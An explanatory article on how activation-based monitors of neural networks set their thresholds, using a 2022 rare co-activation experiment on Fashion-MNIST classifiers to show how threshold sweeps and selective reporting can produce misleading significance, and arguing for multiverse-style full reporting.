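# Threshold choice in activation-based monitors of neural networks, and the risk of cherry-picked significance

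## How a monitor turns activations into an alarm

An activation-based monitor is a program that reads a neural network's internal values while the network is in use and raises an alarm when they differ from those usual in training. Engineers have built such monitors for driver assistance, aircraft landing systems and, more recently, large language models. Many of them have several cut-offs that someone must choose, such as how strong a signal must be before it counts, how seldom an event must have occurred in training to count as rare, and how many rare events justify an alarm. Different choices can give different results on the same network and data. A researcher who tries many combinations and publishes only the one with the most impressive statistics is cherry-picking, and can make a chance result look like a finding. This can happen without intent to deceive, for instance when someone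 stops adjusting the cut-offs as soon as the results look good.

### What there is to watch

A neural network consists of layers of nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, using weights learned in training, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, x), so a sum of 0.7 stays 0.7 and a sum of −1.3 becomes 0. The result is the node's activation on that input. A node with a positive activation is active, or fires. A node with an activation of 0 is inactive, since it contributes nothing to the next layer. Below, "unit" means either such a node or a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a second model that researchers train to rewrite a network's activations as a few active features out of many.

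Engineers watch activations because they usually cannot check the network's answers directly. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that a perception system has no ground truth while it runs. A car's camera software, for example, has no independent record of whether a pedestrian is there. A monitor therefore has to check the prediction indirectly. It can compare the prediction with a second sensor, the laws of physics or the previous video frame, as it could for any software, or it can read the decision mechanism itself, which is an option specific to neural networks.

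A monitor may be meant to catch inputs unlike anything in the training data, gradual change in the incoming data (drift), or wrong answers to ordinary inputs. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) proposed one method for all three. The method records which units in a layer are on and which are off for every correctly classified training input. In operation, it treats a decision with an unseen on/off pattern as less reliable, and frequent unseen patterns as a hint that the data has shifted. However, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a network can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and can fail on one that closely resembles its training data. A monitor that reliably detects unfamiliar inputs may therefore still be poor at detecting errors.

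### Three thresholds in a row

The monitor most relevant here counts pairs of units that fire together but seldom did so in training. Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022) present it in *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*, where they tried nine settings on each of four image classifiers. They reason that groups of units tend to serve particular outcomes. For example, one group fires for pictures of dogs, and an at least partly different group fires for cats. If two units from normally separate groups fire on the same input, the network is doing a computation it rarely did in training.

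To build such a monitor, an engineer first sets an activation threshold, the output value above which a unit counts as active. Zero is the natural threshold for ReLU, but a unit can output a tiny positive number that has no real effect on the result. Myllyaho and colleagues therefore also tried higher thresholds, which they derived from the spread of non-zero activations in each network.

The engineer then runs the training inputs through the trained network again, records how often each pair of units fires together, and counts a pair as rare if its rate is below a chosen threshold. No single threshold suits every network. A large network has room for groups of units that hardly overlap, but in a small one most units contribute to most computations, so very few pairs may fall below a strict threshold.

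The monitor scores each new input by counting its rare co-activations, and flags the input if the score exceeds the alarm threshold. A higher alarm threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed problems.

Each threshold applies to the output of the previous one. If engineers change the activation threshold, they must recompute the rates, and a different set of pairs becomes rare. Typical scores also shift, so an alarm threshold of, say, 50 rare co-activations no longer means the same thing. A result for one threshold is therefore hard to interpret without the values of the other two.

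Other monitors work differently. The 2018 design by Cheng and colleagues compares whole on/off patterns and limits how many units may differ from the nearest recorded pattern. *RangeAD* (2026) describes a detector that checks whether each unit's activation falls inside an interval. *TERMon* (2026) describes a hardware monitor whose eight features include the mean activation after ReLU and the fraction of zeros in a layer. For language models, the usual tool is an activation probe, a small classifier that turns a model's internal activations into a score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that such probes perform poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations. A probe needs no activation or rarity threshold, but someone still has to decide which score triggers an alarm.

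### The co-activation rate

The quantity behind the rarity threshold is the co-activation rate. For units n and m it is

rate(n, m) = (number of inputs on which n and m are both active) / (number of inputs on which n is active).

This is the share of training inputs firing n on which m also fires. The order of the units matters because swapping them changes the divisor, which is the number of times n fired, but not the numerator.

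Suppose the training set has 1,000 inputs, and unit A fires on 200 of them, unit B on 100, and both on 4. Then rate(A, B) is 4/200, or 2%, and rate(B, A) is 4/100, or 4%. At a rarity threshold of 5%, the pair is rare in both directions, and at 1% it is rare in neither. Raising the activation threshold removes weak firings, so A might then fire on 120 inputs, B on 60, and both on 1.

| Activation threshold | A fires | B fires | Both fire | rate(A, B) | rate(B, A) | Rare at 5% | Rare at 1% |
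|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 200 | 100 | 4 | 2% | 4% | both directions | neither |
| Higher | 120 | 60 | 1 | 0.83% | 1.67% | both directions | A with B only |

The procedure of Myllyaho and colleagues checks each pair of active units in both directions, so a pair that is rare both ways adds two to the score and a pair that is rare one way adds one. At the 1% rarity threshold, an input on which A and B both fire strongly would get no points from this pair under the lower activation threshold and one point under the higher.

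The two thresholds interact. A stricter activation threshold leaves fewer active units on each input, and the number of pairs falls faster than the number of units. For example, 200 active units form 39,800 ordered pairs and 180 form 32,220, so losing 10% of the units removes 19% of the pairs. Having fewer pairs pushes scores down, but some of the remaining pairs can become rare, which pushes scores up. Whether scores rise or fall overall depends on the network as well as the thresholds.

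A stricter activation threshold can raise the rates instead of lowering them. In the example, the rates fell because the joint count dropped by 75% while the single counts dropped by only 40%. If the joint count had fallen only from 4 to 3, the rates would have risen to 2.5% and 5%, and the pair would no longer have been rare in one direction at the 5% threshold. An engineer therefore cannot assume that results will change smoothly, or move steadily up or down, across a grid of settings.

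### Why very low rates are poorly estimated

Low joint-firing rates are based on very few events. If a unit fired on 500 training inputs, a single joint firing with another unit gives a rate of 1/500, or 0.2%. A rate below a rarity threshold of 0.1% therefore means that the two units never fired together in training. The same is true for any unit that fired 1,000 times or fewer, or 100 times or fewer if the threshold is 1%.

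The true rate of joint firings could be above 0.1% even if none appear in the data. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) treats the same problem in medicine, where a small trial may record no case of some side effect. With n independent observations and no events, the upper limit of the one-sided confidence interval is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. For 500 firings this gives about 0.6%, six times the rarity threshold. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains a shortcut used in drug safety, dividing 3 by n, which gives the same figure. By the same formula, an engineer would need about 3,000 firings of the unit, none of them joint, to rule out a rate of 0.1%.

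The monitor can err in both directions. If two units have a true joint-firing rate of 0.3%, there is a 22% chance that 500 firings include no joint one, and the monitor will then classify the pair as rare at the 0.1% threshold. If the true rate is 0.05%, there is also a 22% chance of at least one joint firing, and the monitor will then classify a rare pair as normal. A network with 1,000 units has 999,000 ordered pairs, so such errors can affect many entries in the monitor's table.

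A higher activation threshold makes the problem worse because each rate is then based on fewer firings. In the toy example, rate(A, B) fell below 1% because the two units fired together once in 120 inputs. With two joint firings, the rate would have been 1.67% and the pair would not have counted as rare at 1%. The exact upper confidence limit for one event in 120 is about 3.9%, so the data don't show whether the true rate is above or below 1%. These figures assume independent inputs. Frames from the same video resemble one another, so 500 of them carry less information than 500 separate photographs. If a unit never fired in training, its rate is 0/0, and whoever builds the monitor must decide whether its first firing counts as rare.

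### Scoring the monitor

Two rates describe what a monitor does at a given alarm threshold. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of problem inputs it flags. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Suppose four harmless inputs have scores of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and two problem inputs have scores of 5 and 9. If the monitor flags every score above 4, the detection rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is 50%. If it flags every score above 7, the detection rate falls to 50% and the false-alarm rate falls to 0%.

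AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a monitor's performance across all possible alarm thresholds in one number. It is the chance that a random problem input scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. The example has eight such pairs. The problem input scores higher in six and ties in one, so the AUROC is 6.5/8, or 0.81. A score that carries no information gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking of inputs, it can miss problems at the threshold actually in use. For example, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that harmless updates to language models changed the false-alarm rate of probes at a frozen threshold, while AUROC changed little.

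The runway study by Dario and colleagues shows why one needs both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Their object detector made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. A monitor that checked values from the network's last layer before the output raised correct alarms on 4.0% of all images and false alarms on 6.6%. That is a detection rate of about 20% (4.0/20.2) and a false-alarm rate of about 8% (6.6/79.8). On images with heavy random noise, the same monitor flagged 6% of the errors and 46% of the correct results, so an alarm meant the detector was probably right. A second monitor, which measured brightness and other properties of the image itself, caught every error on the noisy images, but only because it rejected every image.

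Studies of rare co-activations have mostly tested instead whether scores differ between groups of inputs, usually with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. Researchers call the result statistically significant if the p-value is below a chosen significance level, usually 0.05. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the significance level is part of the study design and should be fixed in advance, while the p-value is calculated from the data.

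People often misread the p-value as the probability that there is no difference. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found this and similar errors in every group, including trained researchers. Greenland and colleagues also note, more importantly for threshold sweeps, that the calculation assumes nobody selected the result for presentation because its p-value was small. If a researcher tries nine settings and shows the best, that assumption fails, and the risk of at least one false positive grows with the number of settings.

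### Different on average, or recognisable one by one

A monitor's scores can differ significantly between two groups of inputs even if the monitor can't reliably tell which group a single input belongs to. The p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the number of inputs, so with enough inputs even a trivial difference becomes significant. Suppose a test set has 8,000 harmless and 1,000 problem inputs, and the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width whose means are 0.2 standard deviations apart. The p-value would be around 0.000000003, but the AUROC would be only 0.56, and a threshold that flags 1% of harmless inputs would flag 1.7% of problem inputs.

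Psychiatric researchers have met the same difficulty in searching for biological markers of mental conditions. In *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery* (2021), Loth, Ahmad and colleagues calculate that a marker's mean must differ by 1.66 standard deviations between cases and controls for the marker to classify 80% of each group correctly. The differences they collected from autism research ranged from about 0.2 to 1.1.

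Even a monitor that classifies 80% of problem inputs and 80% of harmless inputs correctly may not be good enough, because problem inputs are often rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are problems. The monitor flags 80 of them, along with 1,980 (20%) of the 9,900 harmless inputs, so fewer than 4% of its alarms are correct. *MRI Insights Into Adolescent Neurocircuitry* explains that a group comparison estimates the probability of the marker given the group, while a diagnosis needs the probability of the group given the marker.

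Averages can also hide changes in individual verdicts. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 activation probes and compared each probe's verdicts on each input across runs with different batch sizes and numerical precision. Overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

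A difference in averages may be enough to detect drift, and Myllyaho and colleagues considered their method more promising for drift than for flagging single inputs. If the difference is only 0.2 standard deviations, the mean score of 400 independent problem inputs would lie four standard errors above normal, which is easy to detect. If only a tenth of the 400 are problem inputs, the shift falls to 0.4 standard errors, and an engineer would need about 40,000 inputs to get equally clear evidence.

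## The 2022 rare co-activation experiment, setting by setting

Myllyaho and colleagues tested whether rare co-activations become more frequent when a network misclassifies an image or sees one from a class missing from its training data. They trained four small image classifiers, counted the rare co-activations on each of 10,000 test images, and tested for differences at nine settings per network. Images from the missing class had higher counts than correctly classified images at almost every setting where the researchers found any difference, but the size of that gap varied widely. The gap between correctly and incorrectly classified images appeared at only some settings.

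### Four networks, each with a class missing

The images come from Fashion-MNIST (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017), a public dataset built from the online retailer Zalando's product photographs. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes of equal size: T-shirt/top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot.

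Before training a network, Myllyaho and colleagues removed one class from the training images, which left 54,000. They kept all ten classes in the test set, so 1,000 test images belonged to a class the network had never seen. These untrained inputs represent new kinds of data that reach a system after release. The other 9,000 test images count as correct or incorrect depending on how the network classified them.

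Three of the networks are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image to pick up local patterns. Each has three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 128 filters, and a pooling step after each layer keeps only the largest output in every two-by-two patch. These are followed by two fully connected layers of 64 and 128 units, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. The fourth network is a multilayer perceptron, a simpler design with only two fully connected hidden layers, also of 64 and 128 units.

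CNN-ankle boot has an output for ankle boots but was trained without images of them. This represents a case where the developers know about a class but have no pictures of it. CNN-ankle boot9 has no ankle boot output, to represent developers who don't know the class exists. CNN-shirt has the same structure as CNN-ankle boot but was trained without shirts, so the researchers could check whether the results depend on which class is missing. They used the perceptron, MLP-ankle boot, to check whether the results depend on the type and size of network.

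| Network | Class left out | Accuracy on the other nine | Correct | Incorrect | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-ankle boot | Ankle boot | 91.8% | 8,265 | 735 | 1,000 |
| CNN-ankle boot9 | Ankle boot | 91.7% | 8,256 | 744 | 1,000 |
| CNN-shirt | Shirt | 95.6% | 8,609 | 391 | 1,000 |
| MLP-ankle boot | Ankle boot | 88.4% | 7,960 | 1,040 | 1,000 |

The researchers trained each network once, for 15 passes through the data, with a random seed of 3 that they picked by rolling a 20-sided die. They did not try to maximize accuracy, because a nearly perfect classifier would have left them too few errors to study, but CNN-shirt still made only 391 errors.

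### The two algorithms

The first algorithm builds the table of co-activation rates. It runs every training image through the finished network and finds the active units. For each active unit, it adds one to that unit's entry with every unit active on the same image, itself included. A unit's entry with itself is therefore the number of images on which it fired, and dividing the rest of its row by that number gives the rates. In the convolutional layers, the algorithm reads the values after pooling, since only those reach the next layer. (The printed pseudocode replaces the divisor with 1 partway through each row, so anyone who re-implements it should store the firing counts separately.)

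The rates come from all the training images, including those the network misclassifies. Myllyaho and colleagues point out that if two units often fire together when the network makes a certain mistake, that pair may look normal in the table, and the monitor will then overlook it when the same mistake happens in use.

To score the test images, the second algorithm labels each one correct, incorrect or untrained, then looks up the rate of every ordered pair of active units. For each image, it counts the pairs with rates below 5%, below 1% and below 0.1%. A pair with a rate below 0.1% adds to all three counts, so results at different rarity thresholds overlap, and the nine settings provide less evidence than nine separate experiments would.

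The size of the network largely determines how high the counts can go. If each pooling step halves the height and width of its input, as usual, a CNN of this design has roughly 10,750 units, which form about 116 million ordered pairs. The perceptron's 192 hidden units form 36,672 pairs. Counts in the CNNs reach hundreds of thousands per image, while most images produce a count of zero in the perceptron.

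### A grid that stays near zero

The grid combines three activation thresholds with three rarity thresholds. The lowest activation threshold is zero, and the other two are the 1st and 10th percentiles of each network's own non-zero activations on the training images.

| Network | Zero | 1st percentile | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-ankle boot | 0 | 0.0156 | 0.112 |
| CNN-ankle boot9 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.114 |
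| CNN-shirt | 0 | 0.018 | 0.154 |
| MLP-ankle boot | 0 | 0.0339 | 0.34 |

All three activation thresholds lie in the low tail of the distribution, and even the highest keeps 90% of the non-zero activations. Comparing them can show whether tiny outputs distort the counts, but not what happens if a unit must fire strongly to be counted as active. A threshold at the median would discard half of all firings, and an image that lost half its active units would lose about three-quarters of its pairs. Agreement between the three thresholds is therefore only weak evidence that the method is insensitive to this choice.

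Each network also has one threshold for all its layers, although typical activations may be larger in one layer than in another. A threshold that removes 10% of firings overall could remove far more in a layer with small activations.

Within this narrow range, raising the activation threshold mostly raised the counts in the CNNs, although it left fewer units active. More pairs must have become rare than dropped out of the count. At the 5% rarity threshold, the mean for correct images in CNN-ankle boot rose from 39,026 at zero to 39,735 at the 1st percentile and 45,173 at the 10th. In CNN-ankle boot9 it rose from 26,221 to 37,741. There were exceptions at the 0.1% rarity threshold, where the mean for untrained images in CNN-ankle boot fell from 367 to 360.

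The rarity threshold affects the size of the score much more. In CNN-ankle boot, with the activation threshold at zero, the mean score for correct images falls from 39,026 at a rarity threshold of 5% to 2,088 at 1% and 61 at 0.1%.

### Which differences were significant

At each setting, Myllyaho and colleagues first ran a Kruskal–Wallis test. It ranks all 10,000 images by their count and checks whether the average rank differs between the correct, incorrect and untrained groups by more than chance would explain. Because the test uses ranks, the counts need not follow a bell curve, and a few very large counts cannot dominate the result. A significant result means that at least one group differs from another, but it does not show which groups differ.

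The table gives the p-values for all 36 tests. Values that the paper prints as 0.0 were too small to show at three decimals and appear here as <0.001.

| Activation threshold | Rarity threshold | CNN-ankle boot | CNN-ankle boot9 | CNN-shirt | MLP-ankle boot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5% | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.002 | <0.001 |
| Zero | 1% | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Zero | 0.1% | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 1 |
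| 1st percentile | 5% | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.009 | <0.001 |
| 1st percentile | 1% | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.016 | 1 |
| 1st percentile | 0.1% | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 1 |
| 10th percentile | 5% | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.236 | 0.014 |
| 10th percentile | 1% | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 10th percentile | 0.1% | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 1 |
| **Significant at 0.05** | | **9 of 9** | **9 of 9** | **7 of 9** | **3 of 9** |

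Of the 36 tests, 28 are significant. Six of the eight failures are perceptron tests with a p-value of exactly 1, which the test returns when the groups do not differ in rank at all. Presumably every image scored zero at those settings. The other two failures are in CNN-shirt, with p-values of 0.236 and 0.14. Rare co-activations were plentiful there, but the groups did not differ significantly.

Only two of the nine settings, those with a rarity threshold of 5% and an activation threshold of either zero or the 1st percentile, give a significant result in all four networks. Nobody could have known in advance which settings would do so, and a researcher who had tried only the 1% rarity threshold would have concluded that the method fails in a perceptron.

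Where the Kruskal–Wallis test was significant, the researchers compared each pair of groups with Dunn's test, which uses the same ranks. They applied a Bonferroni correction, which in effect multiplies each p-value by three to account for the three comparisons within a setting. The correction does not account for the number of settings.

| Network | Settings tested | Correct vs untrained | Correct vs incorrect | Incorrect vs untrained |
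|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-ankle boot | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| CNN-ankle boot9 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| CNN-shirt | 7 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| MLP-ankle boot | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **All** | **28** | **27** | **16** | **26** |

Correct and untrained images differ significantly in 27 of 28 settings, and the untrained images have the higher mean in all 28. The exception is the perceptron at the 10th percentile, where the p-value is 0.131. Correct and incorrect images differ significantly in only 16 of 28 settings, all of them in the two CNNs trained without ankle boots, which share an architecture.

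The denominator of 28 leaves out the eight settings that failed the first test. Across the full grid, correct and untrained images differ significantly in 27 of 36 settings (75%), and correct and incorrect images in 16 of 36 (44%). The paper also gives means and medians only for settings that passed the first test, so for CNN-shirt at the 10th percentile, readers can see that the 5% and 1% rarity thresholds gave no significant result, but not how large the gaps were.

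Two errors in the printed results do not affect these totals. In CNN-shirt with the activation threshold at zero, the p-values for correct against untrained and for incorrect against untrained appear to be swapped, because the results are consistent with each other, given the group sizes, only if the two values are exchanged. Both are below 0.05 either way. In CNN-ankle boot at the 1st percentile and 1% rarity, the printed median for correct images is 736, although the medians at the neighbouring activation thresholds are 16 and 33.

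### Where the settings disagree

With the activation threshold at the 10th percentile, CNN-shirt gives a significant result only at the strictest rarity threshold, 0.1%. The perceptron gives one only at the loosest, 5%, whatever the activation threshold. Someone who used the rarity threshold that worked on one of these networks would therefore have found no significant result on the other.

Myllyaho and colleagues attribute the perceptron's behaviour to its size, since a small network has few pairs with very low rates. Consistent with this, only 200 of the 10,000 test images had a rare co-activation in the perceptron, and none had more than one, when the activation threshold was zero and the rarity threshold was 5%. But the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture, because the only small network is also the only one without convolutional layers.

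The activation threshold also had its largest effect in the perceptron. At a threshold of zero, correct images had a mean of about 0.016 rare co-activations. At the 10th percentile the mean was 0.36, about twenty times higher, and one correct image had 9. But the gap between correct and untrained images almost disappeared, because the mean for untrained images was 0.37. Incorrect images had the lowest mean, 0.30. Discarding the weakest tenth of activations produced many more rare co-activations without making them more informative.

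In CNN-shirt, the order of the groups depends on the rarity threshold. With the activation threshold at zero, the means are:

| Rarity threshold | Correct | Incorrect | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38,167 | 33,424 | 42,831 |
| 1% | 2,481 | 2,911 | 3,370 |
| 0.1% | 65 | 222 | 108 |

Misclassified images have the lowest mean of the three groups at the 5% rarity threshold but the highest at 0.1%, where their mean is about twice that of untrained images and more than three times that of correctly classified ones. Misclassified and untrained images switch order in the same way at the 1st percentile, and the 0.1% result at the 10th percentile shows the same order. On the means alone, one could present rare co-activations in CNN-shirt as a sign of either unfamiliar images or errors, depending on the rarity threshold.

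The evidence linking rare co-activations to errors is weak, though. At 0.1%, the p-value for correctly against incorrectly classified images is 1, despite the threefold difference in means, and all three groups have a median of zero. A few extreme images can produce this combination. The highest count among the 391 misclassified images is 30,814, more than a third of the group's total. Without that image, the mean would drop from 222 to 143.

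The order of the groups by rank seems to differ from their order by mean. At the 1st percentile and 0.1% rarity, the three p-values are compatible only if correct images lie between the other two groups in average rank. Untrained images probably rank highest and incorrect ones lowest, since the medians at 1% rarity are 77.5 for untrained images, 52 for correct ones and 38 for incorrect ones. So a typical misclassified image in CNN-shirt seems to have had slightly fewer rare co-activations than a typical correct one. A larger sample might therefore have revealed a difference in the wrong direction, which casts doubt on the suggestion by Myllyaho and colleagues that 391 errors may have been too few to reveal one.

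For CNN-ankle boot9, a small drop in separation is enough to make the result non-significant. At the 5% rarity threshold, the p-value for correct against incorrect images is 0.002 with an activation threshold of zero, 0.009 at the 1st percentile and 0.061 at the 10th. Dunn's test divides the difference in average rank by its standard error, so one can calculate the difference from the p-value and the group sizes. The resulting AUROC for telling incorrect from correct images falls only from about 0.54 to about 0.53, so separation is poor at all three thresholds.

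### How large the gaps were

The p-values for correct against untrained images are similar enough across the CNNs to suggest similar results. The effect sizes are not similar. With the activation threshold at zero, the mean counts and the ratio between them are:

| Network | Rarity threshold | Correct | Untrained | Untrained ÷ correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-ankle boot | 5% | 39,026 | 115,803 | 3.0 |
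| CNN-ankle boot | 1% | 2,088 | 9,445 | 4.5 |
| CNN-ankle boot | 0.1% | 61 | 367 | 6.0 |
| CNN-ankle boot9 | 5% | 26,221 | 77,398 | 3.0 |
| CNN-ankle boot9 | 1% | 1,672 | 7,923 | 4.7 |
| CNN-ankle boot9 | 0.1% | 63 | 153 | 2.4 |
| CNN-shirt | 5% | 38,167 | 42,831 | 1.1 |
| CNN-shirt | 1% | 2,481 | 3,370 | 1.4 |
| CNN-shirt | 0.1% | 65 | 108 | 1.7 |
| MLP-ankle boot | 5% | 0.016 | 0.042 | 2.6 |

At 5%, an unfamiliar ankle boot triggers three times as many rare co-activations as a correctly classified image, while an unfamiliar shirt triggers only 12% more. The medians differ even more. In CNN-ankle boot, the median is 85,318 for unfamiliar images and 9,380 for correctly classified ones, a ratio of nine. In CNN-shirt, the medians are 15,506 and 11,702, a ratio of 1.3. Myllyaho and colleagues acknowledge the smaller margin but conclude that changing the missing class makes little difference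 to their main results. Their conclusion holds for the direction of the gap and mostly for its significance, but not for its size.

The p-values in CNN-shirt again allow a rough estimate of how well the counts separate individual images. At the 1st percentile and 5% rarity, the counts for correct and untrained images differ with a p-value of 0.008. This corresponds to a difference of about 290 places in a ranking of 10,000, or an AUROC of about 0.53.

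The gap is probably small because shirts resemble classes the network was trained on. Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained two larger CNNs on all ten classes of the same dataset. Their more accurate network misclassified 104 of 1,000 shirts as T-shirts, 52 as pullovers and 38 as coats, but classified 974 of 1,000 ankle boots correctly. The other network classified only 670 of the shirts correctly. If a shirt looks much like a pullover, it will presumably activate the units that normally fire together for pullovers, and few of the resulting pairs will be rare. The accuracy of CNN-shirt is consistent with this, since removing the most confusing class made the remaining nine easier to tell apart.

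Other detectors also perform poorly on shirts. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports tests in which a detector treats one class as normal and must identify the other nine as anomalies. Over ten random seeds, the DSVDD method reached an average AUROC of 98.2% with ankle boots as the normal class and 75.5% with shirts. Four other methods scored between 88.9% and 94.0% for ankle boots and between 73.0% and 78.4% for shirts. These figures support the explanation only indirectly, because the 2022 co-activation experiment reversed the task, training on nine classes and leaving one out.

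Ankle boots were also partly familiar to the networks, since sandals and sneakers stayed in the training set. *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks using Distance to Modelled Embedding* (2021) describes a cleaner test of unfamiliarity on the same dataset, with all three kinds of shoe removed from training. A threefold gap despite the presence of other shoes favours rare co-activations. But the experiment had only two missing classes, one with a large gap and the other with a small one, so it provides little evidence about what to expect from a third.

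The two ankle-boot CNNs differ in design by a single output unit. Their ratios nearly match at the 5% and 1% rarity thresholds, but at 0.1% the ratio is 6.0 in one and 2.4 in the other. Each network was trained only once, so it is impossible to tell whether the output unit or chance caused the difference.

The differences between correct and incorrect images are small even where they are significant. In CNN-ankle boot at 5% rarity and the 10th percentile, the means are 45,173 and 46,056, a gap of 2%, and the p-value is 0.001. The medians, 11,978 and 16,338, are further apart, which again shows how strongly a few high counts influence the means.

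### What the counts allow a monitor to do

Myllyaho and colleagues favour using the average count to detect drift, but how clearly drift shows in the count depends on what changes in the incoming data. If a tenth of the incoming images belonged to the missing class, the average count would rise by about 20% in CNN-ankle boot but by only 1.3% in CNN-shirt, with the activation threshold at zero and the rarity threshold at 5%.

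Whether such a rise stands out depends on how much the counts vary, and the paper gives no standard deviations. However, a standard deviation is never smaller than the distance between the mean and the median, so those two figures give a lower limit. Based on the limit for correct images, a monitor would need at least about 240 images to place the rise in CNN-ankle boot four standard errors above normal, and at least 47,000 in CNN-shirt. The true numbers are probably higher because some images have extreme counts, although a monitor that used ranks or medians instead of the mean might need fewer.

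The claim about drift has remained modest. The University of Helsinki's summary of Myllyaho's doctoral thesis, *Lalli Myllyaho defends his PhD thesis On Quality Assurance of Intelligent Systems* (2023), still describes rare co-activations as potentially useful for detecting drift and new kinds of data, and presents the technique as something to develop further.

Flagging single images is harder, because some correctly classified images have very high counts. In CNN-ankle boot, with the activation threshold at zero and the rarity threshold at 5%, the highest count on a correct image is 739,477, while the highest on an untrained image is 494,998. An alarm threshold high enough to avoid flagging any correct image would therefore miss every untrained one. The lowest count on an untrained image is 524. A threshold low enough to flag that image would also flag more than half of the correct images,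 whose median count is 9,380.

Useful thresholds may exist between these extremes, since the medians of the two groups are far apart. The paper does not report detection and false-alarm rates for any of the CNNs, so readers cannot tell how good the best compromise would be. Myllyaho and colleagues expect that flagging single inputs would require further work on all three thresholds and an application that can tolerate some mistakes. They also suggest that some rare pairs may be more informative than others, such as pairs in later layers or pairs that are rare in both directions.

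A stricter rarity threshold does not solve the problem. At 0.1%, the median count for untrained images is zero in all three CNNs at every activation threshold. At least half of the untrained images therefore contain no rare co-activation, and no alarm threshold above zero can catch them. This includes the setting with the largest ratio of means in the experiment, the sixfold gap in CNN-ankle boot.

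For the perceptron, the paper gives enough detail to calculate the error rates exactly. With the activation threshold at zero and the rarity threshold at 5%, 42 of the 1,000 untrained images had a rare co-activation, compared with 131 of the 7,960 correctly classified images and 27 of the 1,040 misclassified ones. A monitor that flagged every image with a rare co-activation would detect 4.2% of untrained images and raise a false alarm on 1.6% of correctly classified ones. The difference is highly significant (the paper reports a p-value of 0.0), but the AUROC is only 0.51. Of the monitor's 200 alarms, 131 would be for correctly classified images.

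## The case for reporting every setting

A researcher who published results from the 2022 experiment for only one setting and one network could have reported a sixfold gap between unfamiliar and correctly classified images, a 12% gap, or no significant difference. If nobody knows the right thresholds, any single choice is arbitrary, and so is a result that depends on it. Advocates of full reporting therefore want researchers to run every setting they could defend, publish all the results, and trust only what holds across them. This shows readers how much a finding depends on the thresholds, and researchers gain little from searching for a favorable setting if they must publish the others too.

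### How the 2022 researchers defend their grid

Myllyaho and colleagues say they used three rarity thresholds, rather than one arbitrary value, because they did not know how rarity would behave in networks of different sizes.

They also chose the 0.05 significance level beforehand, gathered all the data at once, and only then ran the tests. This prevented them from moving the significance level or collecting more data until a result became significant. It would not have stopped them from trying many thresholds and keeping the best, but the paper's tables protect against that by giving the outcome of all 36 tests.

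In their discussion of validity, Myllyaho and colleagues describe a significance level of 0.05 as conservative and worry mainly about missing real differences. They do not discuss how testing many settings can produce false positives.

### Multiverse analysis

Psychologists have developed full reporting into a formal method. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen and colleagues (2016) point out that researchers usually have to process raw data before analysing it. They exclude participants, merge categories and set cut-offs, and each combination of reasonable choices produces a different dataset. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run the same test on all of these datasets. Short and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, note that such choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical rationale. A 1% rarity threshold is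 also defensible but lacks a strong theoretical rationale.

Steegen and colleagues demonstrated the method on a 2013 study that linked women's religiosity to their fertility, with opposite effects for single women and women in relationships. They listed five data-processing decisions and collected alternatives for each, where possible from the original researchers' other publications. For example, those researchers had variously defined high fertility as days 7–14, 6–14, 8–14 or 9–17 of the menstrual cycle. The options gave 180 combinations for the first of the study's two samples. Steegen and colleagues removed 60 inconsistent ones, which left 120.

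The original analysis of this sample had a p-value of 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 datasets gave a p-value below 0.05, about the share expected if there were no effect. In the second sample, 88 of 210 datasets (42%) gave a significant result.

A histogram of p-values is enough to show the first pattern. For mixed results like the second, Steegen and colleagues drew a grid with one cell per combination and shaded the significant cells. The grid showed which choices mattered. Much of the disagreement depended on whether a researcher counted women who had described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner" as single or as in a relationship. They recommend preventing such ambiguities, here by rewording the question, so that fewer arbitrary choices remain.

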